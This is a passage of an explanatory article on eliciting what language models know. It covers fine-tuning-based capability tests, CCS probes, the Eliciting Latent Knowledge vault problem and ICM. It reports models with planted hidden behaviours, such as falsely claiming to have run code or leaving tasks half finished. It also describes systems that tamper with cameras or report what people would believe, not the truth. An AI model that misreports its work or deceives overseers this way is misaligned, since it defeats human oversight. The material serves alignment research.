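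They also compared different behaviours in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Updating 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims and none of it for the other two. This comparison is weaker, because some behaviours may be easier to learn. For example, all five of the Qwen3-8B models with hidden behaviours had trouble learning to leave a task half finished, including the one that already had this hidden behaviour.

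Facts follow a similar pattern within a single model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, directly on biomedical codes. By the tenth pass through the data, the model got every code right that it had occasionally produced before fine-tuning. It was still learning the others up to the twentieth pass. The same training run brought out some facts and taught others, so its overall accuracy would not show how much it did of each.

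### Models that never read about the subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from educational web text and pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained the largest models to answer multiple-choice questions. These models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, though removing the medical material did not noticeably lower their scores in most other subjects. Training on questions did not make up for the missing material, as one would expect if this kind of training mainly brings out what a model has already learned.

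Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training on medical articles a model needed to match one trained on all the data. They compared models trained without medical text to a model that was trained on it and then altered with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject. The RMU model at first predicted medical text much worse than the models never trained on any, but its loss fell almost immediately once the further training began. At the largest size, it needed one-thirteenth as much text to catch up as a model whose training data had the medical tokens removed. Testing the models only before the further training would therefore have ranked the one with the most medical knowledge last.

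The difference was much smaller when the researchers filtered out whole medical documents instead of individual tokens: the filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one. One likely reason is that medical passages remained in other documents, so the filtered model had still seen some medical text.

Slow learning during fine-tuning also doesn't prove that a model never read about the subject. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining without removing the text, and the models then needed substantially more medical fine-tuning to recover than models that had never seen the text. The result comes from one fine-tuning run per model.

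Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter base model only on English text published before 1931, so it should never have seen a computer program. They gave it and a series of smaller models a few Python functions in the prompt, then asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on the modern web, but they solved some problems and improved with size.

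Every correct solution was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that it understood inverse functions. With 100 attempts, though, copying the function and changing a character at random might sometimes work too. Either way, the model produced working Python that it had not learned in pretraining, so success after a few examples does not prove that a model already had the whole skill. (Some later text did slip into the training data, and the model knows about the United Nations. A few misdated documents are unlikely to have taught it much Python.)

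A large amount of fine-tuning nearly removes the difference between the old and modern models, at least on one hard test. The model card for *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version of the 1930 model fine-tuned on 100,000 records of an AI agent doing software tasks. This version solved 4.48% of 446 problems taken from real software projects, averaged over five runs. Its web-trained counterpart, fine-tuned on records from the same source, solved 5.75%, according to Featherless' page on *talkie web coder*. Both scores are so low that there could be a larger difference in ability that the test doesn't measure. Even so, the 1930 model must have learned nearly all its programming from the fine-tuning, which a reader could not tell from its score alone.

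Training on a small amount of data can therefore show whether a model already had an ability, but only if there is a comparison model and the amount of training lets one model improve while the other lags. Without a comparison model, a fast gain is strong evidence that the model already knew isolated facts, but much weaker evidence that it already had a skill.

### When fine-tuning hides what a model knows

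Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to know less than it does. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) took models pretrained on stories, some of which had a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to lose the ability to model the ones with twists. The models' predictions on those stories got worse, but when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, probes could still identify stories with twists about as well as before. With a higher rate, the probes' accuracy fell somewhat more.

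The researchers compared these results with those from a model pretrained without any such stories, which shows how well a probe can do when the model never learned about twists. This comparison is more convincing than probe accuracy alone. But recognising a twist is only part of being able to write one, so the probes don't show that the whole skill survived.

Ordinary training can unintentionally hide knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's network could recite a person's employer as part of a biography, but after fine-tuning on questions with immediate answers, it usually failed to name the employer when asked. Training on facts that a model doesn't know might also teach it to guess, because the training rewards confident answers even when the model has no basis for them. The model could then guess even when it could have retrieved a stored fact. So when a fine-tuned model gives a wrong answer, the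 base model may still have the right one.

### Test scores as lower bounds

A capability evaluation measures what a model does with one prompt, one sampling method and a certain amount of training, so its score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that in many cases researchers have brought out abilities that earlier tests missed, sometimes long after a model's release.

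The results for OLMo3-32B show how loose the bound can be. The model scored below 30% on GSM8K with no examples and 72.2% with 545 bytes added. A larger program reached 78.4%, but even that may not be the limit, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that reaches a given score or prove that a better one doesn't exist.

Evaluators can tighten the bound by trying more prompts and more training, but heavy training changes what the score measures. The 1930 model's score of 4.48% after 100,000 coding examples is a lower bound on what someone could train it to do, but it is almost no evidence of what the model knew beforehand. If anyone can download a model's weights, what it can be trained to do may matter more than what it already knows, since users can train it too. An evaluation is easiest to interpret if it reports scores at several levels of training, from none to as much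 as a determined user could do.

Guessing and leaked answers can also raise a score above a model's actual ability. On a test with four options per question, a score of 25% is no evidence of ability because random guessing would average the same, and a model that has memorised the test questions may fail on new ones. A score can be treated as a lower bound on ability only after the evaluator has ruled out both.

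## Bringing out knowledge without correct labels

Most of the methods described so far need some questions with known answers, to fit a threshold, train a probe or check that a prompt works. But nobody knows the answers to some of the questions people would most like to ask a model, and a model trained on people's own answers may learn to repeat their mistakes. Several methods therefore try to find out what a model knows from the questions alone.

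### Two reporters that look the same in training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some series would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, but a network that predicted it accurately would have to take the swap or the tampering into account. The problem is to get the network to report what happened to the diamond or the camera.

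An obvious approach is to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label simple cases, where they can follow everything that happens, and hope the reporter also answers correctly in complicated ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would fit their labels: a "direct translator", which converts the network's internal representation of events into an answer, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

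In simple cases, people's conclusions are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and nobody can label those cases. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. A base model probably has much of what a human simulator needs, since pretraining rewards it for predicting what people believe.

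Christiano and colleagues look for a method with no conceivable counterexample. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that fails this standard. It would reward reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state, which a human simulator would mostly ignore. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Arguments like this show that training could produce the wrong reporter, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

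### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's hidden states by using its logical properties, such as the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and records the model's hidden state for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No", because otherwise a probe could just detect the last word.

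A linear probe converts the two hidden states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always gave 0.5 to both texts would otherwise have a perfect score.

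Suppose p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. With 0.5 for both, the loss would be 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. But a probe with the two probabilities swapped has the same loss and gives the answer no, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose that in principle does not.

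The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions and left one model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the test sets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across the other five. The models' own zero-shot answers averaged 67.2%, even after the researchers moved the threshold so that half of those answers fell on each side. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%.

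The gain varied a lot between models. T5 gained 12.7 points, while RoBERTa lost 2.2. Several of the models had extra training, for example on answering questions. GPT-J, the closest of the six to a current base model, improved from 56.0% to 61.7%.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The knowledge seems to have survived a prompt that made the model's answers worse. The unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers.

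### Other features that obey the same rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth can also satisfy the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds and does the reverse when it doesn't. A linear probe can't detect every such property, so what it finds in practice depends on which properties stand out in the hidden states.

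To test this, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS on the base model Chinchilla-70B could tell positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but adding it reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word every time. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews.

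Similarly, when the prompt included a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes could succeed by detecting whether her word matched the last word of the text, so they may not have tracked her beliefs.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her opinion of the text in question. On texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so someone who trained just one could easily get one that gives Alice's answers.

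The consistency term may not contribute much even when CCS works. A simpler method takes the difference between the two hidden states for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. The method has no consistency term, but it was 70.1% accurate in Burns and colleagues' tests, and Farquhar and colleagues found that its predictions were similar to those of CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to have the same problem. A language model is likely to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. A probe that finds one of these belief sets is much like the human simulator.

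### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes follow the truth or the model's output by building models for which they knew both. On each of 12 tasks, they fine-tuned eight base models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

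In the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions, the model is about to output the correct answer, so the training data fit both kinds of probe, just as the simple vault cases fit both kinds of reporter. They measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling AUC each probe recovered. The floor, 0.53, came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, came from probes trained and tested on Alice's.

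| Probe | Training questions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Direction of greatest variation | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All, including Bob's | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation | All, including Bob's | 36% |

The probes on middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. This is encouraging for supervised probes, but less so for CCS, which did much worse when trained on all the questions, possibly because mixing Alice and Bob introduced another prominent feature. Training on all the questions is how people would want to use a method that needs no labels.

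These models may also be an easy case. Their training rewarded correct answers whenever Alice appeared, so they had to compute the truth for half of their prompts. A model never trained to answer truthfully might not represent the truth as clearly.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with a base model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a whole set of questions together. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The first requirement, mutual predictability, is

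Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other examples and their labels in the prompt.

The earlier example of two kinds of author shows why this might help. Suppose one author answers three such questions in a prompt. If the first two answers are mistaken, the author is probably uninformed, and the third has a 0.90 probability of being mistaken. If the first two are correct, the third has a 0.94 probability of being correct. Three correct labels are therefore more mutually predictable than three mistaken ones, even though the mistake is more probable on any single question.

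The correct labels score higher here because informed authors agree with one another 95% of the time and uninformed ones only 90%. If the uninformed authors made the mistake 97% of the time, the mistaken labels would score higher. Mutual predictability is highest for the most uniform set of opinions, which may not be the most accurate.

The second requirement, logical consistency, uses simple rules. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. Without such rules, labelling everything "True" can make the labels very predictable. The full score is

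U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually between 20 and 50. With 2,000 examples there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM searches for a good one as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable given all the others.
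4. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).
6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step, so the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 drops from 61% to 2%. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search move away from poor initial labels. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels or use them as examples in a prompt.

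### Matching correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the same model's accuracy when given correct labels, except on Alpaca, where the labels came from people.

| Task | No examples | CCS | ICM | Correct or human labels |
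|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution right? | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this claim true? | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Blogs: which author is a man? | 65 | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM beat the human labels on Alpaca, but this does not show that the model understood helpfulness better than people do. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four, so the model could do better just by making fewer careless errors than a single annotator. The blog task is better evidence of knowledge that people lack, because the correct answers came from the bloggers, who had stated their own gender. Five annotators were about 60% accurate, and the model was about 80% accurate.

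ICM fails when the researcher wants labels that follow a rule the model has no basis for predicting. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", ICM did no better than random guessing.

In a larger test, they used ICM with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train a chat assistant. According to another reward model, the assistant was as good on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

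Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that results like these occur because pretraining already supplied the information that labels would normally provide. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model. Their guarantee of high accuracy also assumes some correct labels, and it is strong only when the true answers have high coherence.

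ICM's score is similar to coherence but can give a different result. In the example with three questions, the mistaken answers have a joint probability of 0.44 and the correct ones 0.34, so coherence favours the mistaken answers. With eight or more questions, coherence would favour the correct ones. The number of questions labelled together can therefore affect the result as much as what the model has learned about each question.

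### Random labels and simpler methods

Much of ICM's gain may not depend on its search. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested parts of the method separately on the same tasks and base models. They measured how much each part closed the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones.

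Prompts with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of its accuracy with correct labels. Randomly labelled examples still show the task and the answer format, and they may recentre the margins, as worked examples did on the logic task. They help less when the labels carry information the model needs. On GSM8K, random labels brought accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels.

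Bootstrapping can supply some of that information. The model first labels some questions without examples. Each prompt for labeling new questions then includes eight of these labeled questions, and the final prompts include up to 128 of the newly labeled ones. When the researchers also corrected contradictions after each round, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models.

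These results support the view that base models can already do most of what these tests measure. They also make ICM's match with correct labels less impressive, since closing most of the gap is easy.

The match also depends on the amount of training data. With about 2,000 examples, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the simple methods did nearly as well as training on correct labels. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple methods improved less, stayed the same or fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from the larger training runs, which would mean they do more than elicit what it already has. They did not test ICM itself with the larger amount of data.

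They had trouble reproducing ICM even on small datasets. With the official code and the settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached 65% and then declined to 60%. Knowing when to stop at the peak would require correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems, although Wen and colleagues report that a member of their own team replicated the findings with separate code and a different base model.

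The prompts in the official code also ended with an unnecessary space, which makes a Llama model predict a number instead of a word. After removing the space, Shrivastava and colleagues got better results both without examples and with randomly labeled examples. Part of ICM's apparent gain may therefore have come from correcting for a poor prompt.

On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaked information from the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all wrong, so the rule required all four to have the same label. A model that was sure London was wrong would therefore also label Saint Petersburg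 correctly, even if it knew nothing about that city.

The leak makes the 90.9% on TruthfulQA unreliable as a measure of what the method achieves without labels. It also affects Shrivastava and colleagues' own TruthfulQA results, because they kept the consistency rule for comparison. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately lower when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

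### Features more prominent than truth

The standard tests also favour these methods because about half of the examples are true, each has a definite answer, and no other feature is more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that each lack one of these properties. It tests bootstrapping, CCS and other probes on the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Bootstrapping replaces ICM because it gives similar accuracy with much less compute.

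They also tested a probe trained with correct labels on the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers. A probe like this might work on hard questions even if people can label only easy ones.

To test prominent features, they asked the 8-billion-parameter model to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed accuracy by less than 2.

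The result with the professor is hard to interpret because a professor's answer would normally be good evidence, so a model that took it into account could be reasoning sensibly. Punctuation is a cleaner test of distraction, and it had much less effect.

The methods failed more clearly on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed the political labels, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, but that wouldn't justify answering with political leaning instead. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

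### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Real data are often unbalanced. Most computer commands are harmless, for instance, and someone looking for malicious ones may have few or no examples. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets of command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and tested whether the methods ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model. Its training used no command data, so the make-up of that data couldn't affect it. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67, while CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75.

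Imbalanced training data did not always hurt CCS. On mathematics solutions, CCS did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were right. In principle, both cases should be difficult. If every solution is wrong, for example, every text ending in "True" makes a false claim, so subtracting the average hidden state of those texts should remove information about truth along with information about the last word.

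The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would score the solutions very high or very low and the opinions in between. They measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the solutions, counting both groups equally. If both groups have the same average score, the share is 90% when the variance is 9 for solutions and 1 for opinions, and 50% when the variances are equal.

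Some methods ranked the solutions with an AUC above 0.8, but the share was below 60% for all of them. Bootstrapping ranked the solutions well but was also confident about the opinions. CCS mostly separated the mathematics from the politics, a difference more prominent than truth.

The same difficulty affects work on moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to three sets of moral judgements, partly because people disagree about the correct labels. If a model's labels match those in such a set, the model agrees with the moral views of the people who labelled it, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than matching the answers to mathematics problems.

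Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. First, they trained a probe on both the CCS loss for the hard questions and correct labels for the easy task. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or its AUC on the easy task. These probes were either random directions in the hidden states or the directions in which contrast pairs varied most.

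Both approaches helped in some cases. Combinations of the second kind of direction were the only method that tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But one of these combinations ranked the solutions worse than other methods on the mixture of mathematics and politics. No method did well on all three challenges, and without correct labels a user could not directly tell which one had failed.
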